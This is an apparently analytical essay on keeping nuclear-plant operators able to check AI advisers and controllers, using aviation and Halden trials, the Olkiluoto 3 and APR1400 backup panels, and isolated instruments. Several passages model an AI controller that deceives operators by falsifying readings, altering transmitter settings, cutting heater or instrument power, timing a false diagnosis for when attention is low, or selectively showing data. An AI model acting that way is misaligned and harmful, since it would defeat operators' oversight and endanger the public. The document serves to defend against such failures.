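An experiment with cockpit checklists, reported in Aviation Today, provides some evidence of the effect. In it, 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose electronic equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. The account does not describe the scenario in detail, but it counts the shutdowns as errors that automation encouraged.

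Digital procedures can also be poorly matched to the screens around them. In *Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined 59 events reported at Chinese plants between 2021 and 2025. About 43 per cent involved an interface problem, such as a label that did not match the wording of the procedure. The odds that staff had departed from the procedure were 2.35 times as high in those events as in the others. For example, if staff had departed from the procedure in half of the other events, they would have done so in about 70 per cent of the events with an interface problem.

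A procedure that retrieves its own readings keeps operators from looking at the wrong label. However, if its designers linked a step to the wrong sensor, it will retrieve the wrong reading every time, and no operator will be looking for the label. The Chinese figures cover only events serious enough to report, so they are weak evidence of how often such mismatches occur or how often crews notice them in time.

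### Crews who lose their computer-based procedures

*Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (Roth and O'Hara, 2002) studied what happened when a plant added advanced interfaces, including computer-based procedures, to a conventional control room. When crews lost the computer-based procedures in a simulator, they reportedly went back to paper and to working as a team of three, and managed the change well because they had used the old method recently.

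That is good evidence that some crews can go back to paper procedures, but not that all can. Operators who trained only on the computer would have to learn during the emergency how to divide the reading, checking and acting among themselves. They might know how to read a paper procedure but be slow to find the right meters, or forget an instruction that the computer had always tracked for them.

Staffing could be a bigger obstacle than skill. If a plant has used computer-based procedures to justify a smaller crew, there may be no third person to fill the old role. The time margin for a credited manual action should then be based on how fast the smaller crew works with paper procedures it hasn't used for a long time.

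A trial that only switches the computer off tests the easier case. If the computer keeps running but evaluates a step wrongly, the crew gets no signal to fetch the paper copy.

### Automation that works as designed

An experiment that makes an aid go silent or give a wrong prompt represents only some of the ways automation can fail. In a 2023 paper, Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson argued that researchers had understood automation failure too narrowly. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, lists their categories, which run from the machine to the organisation around it:

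- **Elementary failures** are faults in the automatic system itself, such as a programming error, broken hardware or a lost power supply.
- **Systemic failures** arise from the way the system is connected or used. A faulty sensor may feed it bad data, two automatic systems may work against each other, or one may hide a fault in the equipment it controls.
- **Breakdowns between people and automation** include misleading support, hidden changes of mode, and automation that blocks an action the operator needs to take.
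- **Human and organisational mistakes** include poor training, wrong settings and a mistaken understanding of what the system does.

Skraaning illustrates systemic failure with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. An automatic function pushed the aircraft's nose down because a sensor falsely indicated that it was too high, and the pilots could not keep control. The function did what its designers intended, so a test of the software alone with correct data would have found nothing wrong.

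A controller can also hide a fault even when every reading is accurate. Suppose 0.03 m³ of water is entering and leaving the tank in the earlier example each second when a leak starts below it. The leak grows by 0.001 m³ per second every minute. A good level controller opens the inlet valve to compensate, so the level stays steady. If the valve can admit at most 0.05 m³ per second, it will be fully open after 20 minutes. The level then starts to fall and drops three metres in about 14 minutes.

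If the valve had not moved, the level would have dropped by nearly 40 centimetres in the first five minutes, and the operator could have dealt with the leak while it was small. With the controller, the operator takes over when the leak is large and the valve is already fully open. Even a level gauge that no AI can alter would have shown nothing unusual for 20 minutes. The inflow meter would have revealed the problem, but only to someone who asked why a tank with a steady level needed so much water.

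The controller also gave the operator those 20 minutes, so the operator might not be better off without it. An alert operator, or an adviser that pointed out the rising inflow, could have used the time to find the leak. The Halden project has planned experiments on this kind of failure, with individual operators running a simulated small modular reactor. In one proposed scenario, the automation has no information about a process failure and continues to pursue its usual goals, which hides the failure from the operator.

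### Trials of AI advisers

The clearest trial of rival designs comes from aviation. In *A Pilot Study*, presented at a 2025 workshop, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues randomly assigned 23 volunteer pilots to one of two AI assistants. One was a language model, Claude 3 Opus, which answered questions and had access to aircraft manuals and other aviation material. The other, LISA, compared the state of the flight with records of past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

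The pilots flew a heavily loaded light aircraft from a simulated mountain airport in extreme heat. On the first flight the engine was failing, and the only sign was a slightly low engine speed. The right decision was to abandon the take-off. None of the pilots with the language model did so, compared with 80 per cent of those with LISA.

On the second flight the engine worked, but the wind favoured a runway that led towards a canyon. The safer choice was to take off in the opposite direction with the wing flaps up, although most training aircraft climb better with the flaps slightly extended. All the pilots with LISA cleared the mountains, but only 4 of the 11 with the language model did. LISA's warnings about the runway and the flaps most likely helped.

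By then, nine of those 11 had stopped using the model. The other two asked it about the flaps, got the answer that suits most training aircraft, and crashed. According to Arnold and colleagues, the advice removed doubts that could have saved a pilot. Like the altitude that the controller read to the Aeroperú crew, it agreed with a mistake the pilot was already inclined to make.

The trial shows that wrong advice can contribute to a crash, but it cannot show how often. On the second flight, five of the nine pilots who did not consult the model also crashed. The model dates from early 2024 and is far weaker than current ones, so its error rate is a poor estimate of theirs. The comparison also favoured LISA, because it had learned from accident reports and the researchers based both flights on real accidents.

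LISA gave no wrong warnings in the trial, so nobody knows whether the pilots it helped would have noticed one. The students in Skitka's study also received short, timely prompts, and they followed most of the wrong ones. LISA used the same flight data as the pilot, so a false airspeed could have misled the pilot and also made LISA's warnings wrong.

Another approach is to help people judge the advice for themselves. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* describes an experiment in which participants made a high-stakes decision with a recommendation from an AI. The researchers varied how reliable the AI was and how much of its information the participants could see. Participants who had the relevant information performed better, relied less on bad recommendations, and could recognize the AI's limits.

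This result does not necessarily contradict the medical study in which explanations made little difference, because an explanation gives reasons for the AI's conclusion, while the underlying information lets a person reach a different one. However, the nursing experiment suggests a limit, because highlighting relevant data did not protect people who could also see a misleading prediction. In a control room, the method would work only if the information were true and reasonably complete. If the AI controller chose which readings to share, it could lead the operator to its own conclusion while the operator's judgement seemed independent.

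### Prototypes for nuclear control rooms

Researchers building AI support for nuclear operators have mostly published tests of whether the software works, and have seldom tested whether an operator would notice its failures.

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) built AutoGraph, software that carries out procedure steps on a digital control room's own screens. They first recorded where each button and reading appears on the screens of a simulated Chinese gas-cooled reactor, then linked these locations in a graph that shows which screens lead to which readings. Given a written step, the software finds a route through the graph and clicks along it as an operator would.

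Six graduate students completed 29 checks, such as whether a particular pressure was 13.86 megapascals, with a reward for the fastest. AutoGraph was faster than the students in every scenario. The students made two errors on one check, for which the researchers' model estimated a 0.8 per cent probability of error. If each student made the check once, the observed rate was two in six. The sample is tiny and the students were in a hurry, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about using such estimates to decide how much to trust an operator.

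The test involved looking up readings, not responding to an accident, and it included no wrong readings or steps that AutoGraph had misunderstood. The design usefully lets an operator watch the clicks. However, software that can click anything on an operator's screen could also operate every pump and valve the screen controls, unless its designers restrict it.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the same group that builds on AutoGraph and also models the operator. One part of the system identifies the event from plant data, and another finds the relevant steps on the screens. A simulated "cognitive twin" estimates how long the operator will need and how heavy the workload is. A language model helps estimate the chance of human error. If the combined risk is low, the system may help the operator find the right screen. If it is high, the system only suggests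 actions, explains the risk and waits for the operator's approval.

The researchers tested the guidance during a simulated reactor shutdown. They describe three graduate students in one passage and six participants in another. The predicted times agreed closely with the recorded cursor movements, and the predicted workload agreed with questionnaires. These results support the model of the operator, though the group was small. The experiment did not compare performance with and without the guidance, so it does not establish that the guidance improved safety.

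The system requires human approval when it estimates that the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake, which is when approval is least valuable. Estimating human error can also take up to 150 seconds, half the time available in the five-minute tank example. A continuous estimate of the operator's attention would be very useful to an AI controller trying to choose a moment when nobody would notice a false diagnosis.

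Argonne National Laboratory's assistant separates the diagnosis from the explanation. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, combined GPT-4 with PRO-AID, a program that checks whether sensor readings obey physical laws. In a simple heat exchanger with equal flows on both sides, for example, the hot stream should cool by as much as the cold stream warms. The difference between the two is called a residual:

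residual = (hot inlet − hot outlet) − (cold outlet − cold inlet)

The residual should be close to zero. If the sensor at the hot outlet reads 10 °C too high, the residual becomes −10 °C. A single residual cannot show which sensor is wrong, so PRO-AID compares several residuals that use different sets of sensors and looks for the fault that would produce the observed pattern.

The team tested this on a loop of liquid sodium by adding 10 °C to one thermocouple's reading. About a minute later, five residuals, all of which used that thermocouple, moved away from zero. PRO-AID identified the fault, and GPT-4 correctly explained the diagnosis and why the pattern did not fit other faults.

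GPT-4's answers about individual sensors were less convincing. It described a healthy thermocouple as having a rising average and increasingly inconsistent readings, then correctly concluded that it was working normally. An operator could not easily have told from the description why this sensor was healthy and the other one faulty.

Because the diagnosis comes from equations, an engineer can check it without trusting the language model. This is an important advantage over an adviser whose language model also makes the diagnosis. But PRO-AID still depends on the readings, and a controller that can alter enough of them can make the equations balance, as in the earlier tank example. The published test covered one fault and did not involve operators. Argonne National Laboratory says that PRO-AID has since been used in studies with nuclear operators on a full simulator, but its description gives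 no results.

In *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI*, two licensed three-person crews compared a support system with an analogue control room. The evaluation produced advice about style, operation and design, but did not measure how crews cope when the system is wrong. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers on trust in automation and AI and concluded that researchers had not yet studied the particular risks of nuclear operations in relation to trust in language models.

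Plants are adopting document assistants before those studies have been done. According to Axios, three industry organisations helped to develop and validate NIVA, the assistant now available to American plants. It is worth checking that such a tool usually answers correctly, but the nursing experiment shows why it is also necessary to test how people perform when the tool is wrong.

### A better average and a weaker check

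The case for AI advice is strong when the adviser is much more reliable than an unaided person. A calculation with Skitka's error rates can illustrate this, but only roughly, because the rates come from students. The calculation assumes that the adviser misses 1 event in 1,000 and that operators always respond to a correct warning.

| Arrangement | Events missed per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Operator alone, missing 3 per cent | 3,000 |
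| Adviser and an operator who misses 41 per cent of what it misses | 41 |
| Adviser and an operator who still misses only 3 per cent | 3 |

Adding the adviser cuts the number of missed events by more than 98 per cent, even though it makes the operator a much poorer check. A plant that refused the adviser to keep its operators alert would therefore be less safe, at least for accidental errors. But if a plant installed the adviser and still assumed that operators miss only 3 per cent, its safety analysis would predict 3 missed events when the true figure was 41.

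The trade-off looks worse if the adviser might mislead on purpose, because it could choose when to fail. The operator's 41 per cent miss rate would apply on that occasion, and years of good advice would have made the operator less likely to check.

Short experiments probably underestimate this last effect. The students in Skitka's study used their aid for little more than an hour and saw it fail 12 times. Stein warns that if a system is reliable, people may learn that checking it is usually unnecessary, so that its worst failures come after they have stopped checking. A realistic trial would therefore give operators a reliable adviser for months before it made its first serious mistake.

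## Instruments, panels and people outside the AI's reach

Operators who have learned to rely on an AI adviser need something to check it against when it is wrong. They can use an AI-free information path, which runs from the physical process to the operator outside the AI's reach, such as a gauge on a pipe, a wire to a separate panel, or a colleague who goes and looks.

### Instruments that work without electronics

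A direct-reading instrument shows a quantity through a simple physical effect, without software. Sight glasses, Bourdon gauges and mechanical valve-position indicators are common examples.

A sight glass is a transparent vertical tube that joins a tank near the bottom and near the top, so the water stands at about the same height in both. It needs no power, but if dirt blocks the lower connection, the glass keeps showing the old level. It also reads too low when the water in the tank is much hotter than the water in the glass, because hot water is less dense. At 285 °C, roughly the temperature in a steam generator, water is only about three-quarters as dense as lukewarm water, so three metres of it in the tank would balance only about 2.2 metres of lukewarm water in the glass.

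A Bourdon gauge measures pressure with a curved, flattened metal tube that is sealed at one end. Pressure inside the tube straightens it slightly, and a lever and gear use this movement to turn a pointer. Too much pressure can bend the tube permanently. A closed valve in the connecting pipe can trap the old pressure, so the pointer stays still even when the process pressure changes. A gauge ten metres below the pipe it serves reads about 1 bar too high unless a technician has allowed for the water in the connecting line.

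A mechanical valve-position indicator is a pointer fixed to the valve's stem. It is better evidence of the valve's position than the light at Three Mile Island, which showed only the command sent to the valve. However, if the disc that blocks the flow has broken off the stem, the pointer will move without it. A pointer at "closed" also doesn't show whether the valve has sealed.

The main drawback of all three is that somebody has to stand near them. To put a Bourdon gauge for reactor pressure in the control room, designers would have to run a pipe of radioactive water into the room at about 155 bar. Staff can seldom enter the containment building while the reactor is running, and radiation may keep them out after an accident. Neutron flux has no simple effect that could move a pointer. Most reactor readings therefore need a transmitter, which turns the measurement into an electrical signal.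 A camera pointed at a gauge would let people read it from a distance, but a digital picture passes through software, and an AI that could alter the picture could alter the reading.

Direct-reading instruments are most useful on tanks, pumps and valves outside the containment, such as the tank that supplies auxiliary feedwater.

### Splitting a signal before it reaches the AI

A transmitter doesn't have to put the reading within the AI's reach. Many send it as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. For a tank level between 0 and 100 per cent,

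current = 4 + 0.16 × level

so a half-full tank produces 12 milliamps. A simple needle meter can display this without software. The meter and the AI can share the sensor, provided that the signal splits before it enters any of the AI's equipment. If the wire runs to the AI first and then to the meter, the AI supplies the meter's reading.

The split also needs an isolator, which copies the signal onto a separate circuit so that a fault on one branch does not affect the other. Without it, a fault in the AI's input card might draw off 2 of the 12 milliamps before they reached the meter, and the meter would show 37.5 per cent. Many modern transmitters accept digital messages over the same two wires, including commands that change the measuring range. An AI that could send such a command could deliberately make a half-full tank read full on a meter it had no other connection to. An isolator that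 passes only the current blocks these messages, and some transmitters have a physical switch that makes them ignore commands to change their settings.

Measurements that are already digital can go to the AI over a one-way link like Purdue's data diode. A fibre-optic cable can have only a light source at the plant's end and only a detector at the AI's end, so no data can travel back. The AI's commands to valves and pumps then need a separate route that ends at the equipment.

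The backup instruments also need their own power supply. An AI that cannot falsify their readings can still switch them off if it controls their circuit breaker.

Splitting one sensor's signal between the AI and the operator's meter is cheaper than installing a second sensor, but it lets the AI know exactly what the meter shows, which is a disadvantage only if the AI is adversarial. In the tank example, the controller used the true value from one flow meter to adjust the other two readings so that all three agreed. If the operator's meter had a separate sensor that the AI could not read, the AI would have to estimate the value, and an error might reveal that the other readings were false. A controller with a good model of the plant could probably estimate the value quite well, so a separate sensor would make deception harder but would not guarantee detection. Withholding its data would also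 deprive the controller of useful information.

### The conventional panel at Olkiluoto 3

Some plants already have backup panels, though their designers were guarding against failures of conventional digital equipment. At Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, the three operators on a shift each have eight screens and share three large wall displays. The Safety Information and Control System (SICS), a set of conventional panels with partly analogue displays and controls, is at one side of the room. *Human Factors Assessment of a new control room system* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes the SICS as a backup in case the computerised workstations are unavailable.

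According to NS Energy, the main aim of Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, in reviewing this plant's control systems was to verify that the safety automation did not depend on the systems in everyday use. STUK approved the design in April 2014 but wanted more analysis of what could happen if the system failed (Dalton, 2014, *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*).

The plant's design also included a separate automatic system to trip the reactor if the main protection computers failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2010 report on diversity describes this system as having its own sensors, although it shared some signals with the main system so that each could check the other. The design, which was not yet final, also included hardwired manual controls. The separate sensors belonged to the automatic trip system, so they do not by themselves make the meters on the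 SICS panel independent. An owner who wanted to rely on one of those meters would have to trace its wire back to the sensor.

The word "hardwired" needs checking too. The automatic trip system was to use programmable logic chips. These run no ordinary program, but engineers normally configure them with software tools. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) counts logic developed this way as software. If an AI helped write or load the configuration, the chips would be within its reach.

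Designers of the same type of reactor have made different choices elsewhere. A March 2011 revision of EDF Energy's *PCSR*, a safety report for the British version, put the SICS in the top safety class and added another system, NCSS. The IAEA notes that countries differ on whether such backup systems should use analogue or programmable parts, and that there is no consensus on how much diversity is enough.

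Finnish rules also call for a supplementary control room, independent of the main one, with local controls for shutting down the reactor and removing its remaining heat (STUK, 2022). The second room would help against an AI that falsified displays, but only if the room's readings did not come from that AI.

### The APR1400's backup display and switches

The APR1400 is a South Korean pressurised-water reactor. The *APR1400 Design Control Document Tier 2* (2018), which Korea Electric Power Corporation and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power wrote for an American licence application, describes the reactor's backup in unusual detail.

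Wires from the safety sensors run to cabinets of conventional analogue circuits, which copy and isolate the signals before they reach the safety computers. One copy goes to those computers and another to a backup display on a separate console in the control room. The backup display is also digital, but it runs on a different kind of equipment from the safety computers and has a different power supply.

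The two systems therefore share sensors and analogue circuits. The designers accept this because a software error cannot affect either. A broken sensor could still cause both displays to show wrong readings.

The backup display covers 38 quantities, including the temperature at the top of the core, the water level in the reactor vessel and the pressure in the containment. Six of them are margins to boiling, which would have been very useful to the crew at Three Mile Island. These margins are calculated, so they depend on the backup display's own software as well as the sensors.

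To keep the water-level reading outside an AI's reach, a plant would have to separate the instrument's heater supply as well as its measurement signal. The instrument uses pairs of thermocouples, and one in each pair has a small heater. Water carries the heat away, so the two temperatures stay close together, while in steam the heated one becomes much hotter. If the heater loses power, the temperatures stay close together even in steam, and the instrument indicates water. A controller that could switch off the heater could hide a falling level without interfering with the signal. In the APR1400, a computer normally controls the heater power, but a manual switch transfers that control to the backup display system.

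The console has 11 manual switches that start safety injection, auxiliary feedwater and containment spray, and close the main steam lines and the containment's isolation valves. Operators must turn an enabling switch first. The switches' wires bypass the safety computers and end at modules that pass commands to the equipment. For safety injection and auxiliary feedwater, those modules give priority to whichever command puts a component in its predefined safe state. An operator's command to start an injection pump should therefore override an AI controller's command to stop it. The same rule might make it hard for an operator to cancel a needless start.

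Most data links from the safety systems to ordinary computers are one-way, but one link runs in the opposite direction. When an operator selects a component on an ordinary screen, this link brings up that component's controls on the safety system's touch panel. The link cannot operate anything, but an AI running the ordinary screen could bring up the controls for the wrong valve, and the operator would have to notice the error from the label.

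After a software failure, the ordinary screens could mix wrong readings from the failed safety computers with correct ones from other systems. The backup display would then be valuable even if it added no new information, because operators could use it to tell which readings to believe.

### One reading and one control for each safety function

A set smaller than the APR1400's 38 quantities is easier to protect from an AI. The table gives one possible set for the five critical safety functions of a water-cooled reactor, with manual controls like the APR1400's.

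| Safety function | Reading | Where to split off the signal | How it can mislead | Manual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the reaction | Neutron flux | After the detector's amplifier, before any computer | Less dense water beside the core lets more neutrons reach the detector, so the reading can rise when power does not | Reactor trip switches |
| Removing heat from the core | Temperature at the top of the core | At the thermocouple wires, before a computer averages them | A heat-damaged thermocouple may show the temperature at another point along its wire | Auxiliary feedwater switches |
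| Keeping enough coolant | Water level in the reactor vessel | At the thermocouple wires, with a separate heater supply | The sensor indicates water if its heater fails | Safety injection switches |
| Sealing the containment | Positions of the isolation valves | At a separate pair of contacts on each valve's position switch | The stem may have moved without the valve sealing | Containment isolation switch |
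| Keeping the containment intact | Containment pressure | After the transmitter, before any computer | A fall may mean that the sprays are working or that the building is leaking | Containment spray switches |

The APR1400's backup display does not show the positions of the isolation valves, so operators relying on it would have to judge the seal from indirect signs, such as water collecting in a sump in the neighbouring auxiliary building. Adding the valve positions to the display would be worthwhile if an AI could reach the valves' position lights but not the valves themselves.

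Operators can learn the weakness of each reading and check some readings against others. If the vessel is losing water and containment pressure is rising, for example, the water is probably escaping inside the containment. If the pressure is steady, the water may be leaving through a broken steam generator tube.

### Field operators and outside callers

A field operator who reads a gauge, looks at a valve stem or listens to a pump gives the control room information that does not reach it by cable. However, if a tablet gives the operator directions to the valve and the expected reading, it could send them to the wrong valve or make a doubtful reading look right. An open question such as "What does the gauge show?" is also more likely to get an honest reading than "Can you confirm it is at 50 per cent?", which invites agreement.

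The message must also get back unaltered. Some plants have sound-powered telephones, which run on the energy of the speaker's voice and, like a sight glass, need no power supply or software.

Field operators are most useful against slow changes because they need time to walk to the instruments. In the tank example, an operator who needed ten minutes to reach the gauge would arrive five minutes after the tank had emptied. If the tank took 100 minutes to empty, the same walk would leave plenty of time. The plant still has to keep enough people on shift, though, and one reason for buying automation may be to have fewer.

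Information from outside callers is free, but crews vary in how they respond to it. When consultants tested the Olkiluoto 3 control room in 2019, one scenario included a telephone call meant to prompt the crew to evacuate to the remote shutdown station. Leitner and Miller report that some crews wanted to leave very quickly and others did not want to leave at all. The crews were sometimes unsure what the testers expected, so the result is weak evidence of how they would act in a real emergency. Still, it suggests that a plant should decide in advance what a caller's report can justify, because a false call could otherwise lead a crew to abandon the control room. A reasonable rule would be to ask where the caller's information comes from and then check it on an instrument outside the AI's reach.

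### The adviser who joined the crew

Many plants also have a shift technical adviser, an engineer who is supposed to take a broader view while the crew works through its procedures. The adviser might be a good check on a crew that trusts its screens too much.

Experiments at Halden were less encouraging. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) summarises a study with Swedish operators in which the adviser helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crews' general performance. He did not act as the independent check that the role called for, plausibly because he worked as a member of the team and took on tasks from the supervisor. The researchers also noticed that an adviser had a better overview when he watched the crew on video from another room.

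*An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators' Perception of Groupthink* (Kaarstad, Mc Donald and Odéen, 2024) describes a later experiment that tested this directly. Five licensed crews each went through six complex scenarios. The adviser sat beside the supervisor, at a separate desk in the same room, or in a different room. He could see the plant data and see and hear the crew from all three places.

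The adviser's position made no difference to the crew's performance, but expert observers judged that he acted more independently from the separate room. They also saw groupthink, in which the wish to agree keeps a group from seriously considering alternatives, with all three seating arrangements, most often when the adviser was in the same room as the crew. The researchers thought it had not affected the overall results because each episode was short and involved only one of several events in a scenario.

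With only five crews, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on performance. A more basic limit, for a plant with an AI controller, is that the adviser saw the same plant data as everyone else. Moving him to another room can protect his judgement, but a false display would still mislead him. A better test would give the adviser only readings outside the AI's reach and have him write down his view of the plant before talking to the crew.

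Kaarstad and colleagues also interviewed two crews about avoiding groupthink. The operators suggested that a leader should speak last or not at all, and that engineering and maintenance staff could take a separate look. Both ideas require few resources, but the second is a safeguard against an AI only if those colleagues look at the equipment itself rather than the same data the operators see.

### Paper procedures and preset conditions

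If the computerised procedures are unavailable or suspect, the crew can follow paper ones to use a backup panel. Printed copies can go out of date, so somebody has to replace them whenever the plant changes. A crew used to computer-based procedures also has to practise returning to paper.

The procedures should specify when to act without consulting the AI. Otherwise the crew has to decide during the emergency whether to trust it, and the AI may take part in that discussion.

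The tank example shows how to set such a condition. The tank starts with three metres of water and loses 0.6 metres a minute, and the operator needs two minutes to diagnose the problem and refill the tank. Suppose the rule is to start refilling when the independent gauge falls to two metres, whatever the screens show. The gauge reaches two metres after 100 seconds, which leaves 200 seconds before the tank is empty. The operator needs 120 seconds, so the margin is 80 seconds. If the gauge reads half a metre too high, the true level is only 1.5 metres and the margin shrinks to 30 seconds. A higher limit would give more time but cause more needless refilling if the level normally fluctuates.

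Preset conditions work best for actions that do little harm when they are unnecessary. Stopping safety equipment by mistake can do serious harm, as Three Mile Island showed. A plant could therefore require operators to confirm on the independent instruments that the reactor no longer needs the equipment before they stop it, rather than rely on the AI's information alone.

Automatic protection can make these rules easier to follow. Under the Finnish regulations that STUK describes, automatic systems must be able to keep a plant under control long enough for operators to consider and carry out the right actions. This would help against an AI controller only if the protection had its own sensors.

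Written working rules can change what crews check. Bye describes an experiment with a computer-based procedure system that sometimes evaluated a step wrongly. The participants, unlicensed operators at a training centre, noticed when it showed a red cross beside a condition that the plant had met, but not when it showed a green tick beside a condition that the plant had not met. In a follow-up at a plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, because the plant's rules required it and its training reinforced it. This is encouraging, although Bye asks how so much checking affects the crew's workload. A misleading AI would presumably show false ticks rather than false crosses, so a rule to check only surprising results would be of little use.

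### Drills without the AI

In some drills, instructors should switch the AI off to test whether operators remember small steps, such as turning the APR1400's enabling switch. In others, they should leave it running with false displays. In a few, the independent gauge should be the faulty instrument, so that crews do not learn to assume one source is always right. Instructors should include field operators and telephone calls in the drills, and measure how long the crew takes to act.

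Realistic exercises need a lot of staff. The Olkiluoto 3 tests used six licensed crews in 12 trials, each planned to last three to six hours. Three human-factors specialists and three simulator trainers observed each three-person crew, and another person played every caller. The disturbances included faulty digital controls and the loss of the electronic operating manual. Routine drills could use far fewer observers but would still take operators away from their normal shifts.

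The APR1400's designers plan to test its backup display and switches during outages. These tests show whether the equipment works, but not whether a crew would think of using it.

### Panels that nobody uses

Crews may ignore a backup panel that they rarely need. Leitner and Miller give "crew is not going to SICS" (the backup panel) as an example of a success criterion for a scenario in the Olkiluoto 3 tests. That is sensible when the workstations work, because moving to the panel would be slower. But if crews always succeed in training by staying away from the panel, they may hesitate to use it when they need to.

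Operators could use the panel every day, for example by writing down its readings once a shift and comparing them with the screens. This would keep the crew familiar with the panel, and the log would reveal slow drift in the instruments. The check would also add a routine task, which people may do carelessly when the numbers nearly always agree.

The NRC cites a 2006 nuclear industry report that called for research on which backups to provide, when to switch to them and how to fit them into the control room. In an NRC study published in 2008, independent experts ranked 64 research issues on new technology and put operating with degraded instruments among the 20 in the top category. Neither dealt with a main display that looks normal but shows false information, which is the hardest case for deciding when to switch.

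### Too few readings to find the cause

Five readings can show that the core is losing water without showing why, and a crew that does not know the cause may choose a poor remedy. At Halden, operators had trouble with unusual versions of an accident because the procedures did not match the plant's condition. In one study that Bye describes, crews rated better at thinking as a team diagnosed a complex version of an accident sooner (a correlation of −0.60 between rating and diagnosis time), but the ratings had almost no relation to diagnosis time in the standard version (0.01). A crew with only a small panel would have less information for diagnosing the complex version.

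However, the crew does not always need a diagnosis straight away. If the vessel is losing water, operators can start safety injection before they look for the leak. Five readings are probably enough for that kind of action, but they are not enough for a long recovery, in which operators must choose between pumps, find leaks and eventually stop the safety equipment. A set closer to the APR1400's 38 quantities would support more of this work, but the plant would have to keep many more instruments, wires and displays outside the AI's reach for decades.

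### Conflicts between readings

More instruments also mean more conflicts. If each independent instrument develops a misleading fault once in ten years, the crew will see a false conflict about once every two years with five instruments and nearly four times a year with 38. The AI might never falsify anything in the life of the plant, in which case almost every conflict would come from a broken gauge and crews would reasonably expect the same explanation next time. If the plant shut down at every conflict, the owner would soon want to remove the panel.

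It would help to have three instruments for each of the five functions and a rule that the crew acts only when at least two of the three agree. If faults are independent and each lasts a week before repair, two instruments for the same function will be wrong at the same time only about once in 170 years across all five functions. This requires 15 instruments instead of five, and a repair about every eight months. At least one of the three should be a different type, since heat like that at Fukushima could make three identical gauges give wrong readings together.

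A conflict also need not lead to a shutdown. The crew could read another instrument or send somebody to look, and take the preset action only if the independent readings crossed the limit. This takes some time, so designers should allow for it when they set the limit.

### Losing the AI's help with ordinary faults

Removing a good AI adviser would probably lead to more accidents from ordinary faults, as the previous section's calculation suggests. The AI can instead keep advising the crew while a few instruments, switches and people remain outside its reach, which gives the crew an AI-free path. Independent checks inevitably take away some of the benefit of good advice, because a crew that checks a separate gauge first acts later than one that follows the advice at once. In the tank example, the operator has three minutes to spare and so has time for a 30-second check. If the tank emptied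 in two and a quarter minutes, the same check would make the operator too late to act on a correct warning. A function that leaves so little time needs automatic protection with its own sensors, because an operator cannot back it up reliably with or without the AI.

Extra equipment can cause faults. At Olkiluoto 3, several systems sent commands to the same equipment through one type of module, and the supplier proposed adding a second type so that a single defect would not disable them all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that staff at the Finnish regulator thought this might add considerable complexity. A needle meter on an isolated wire adds much less complexity, which is a good reason to start with the few readings and controls the crew cannot do without.
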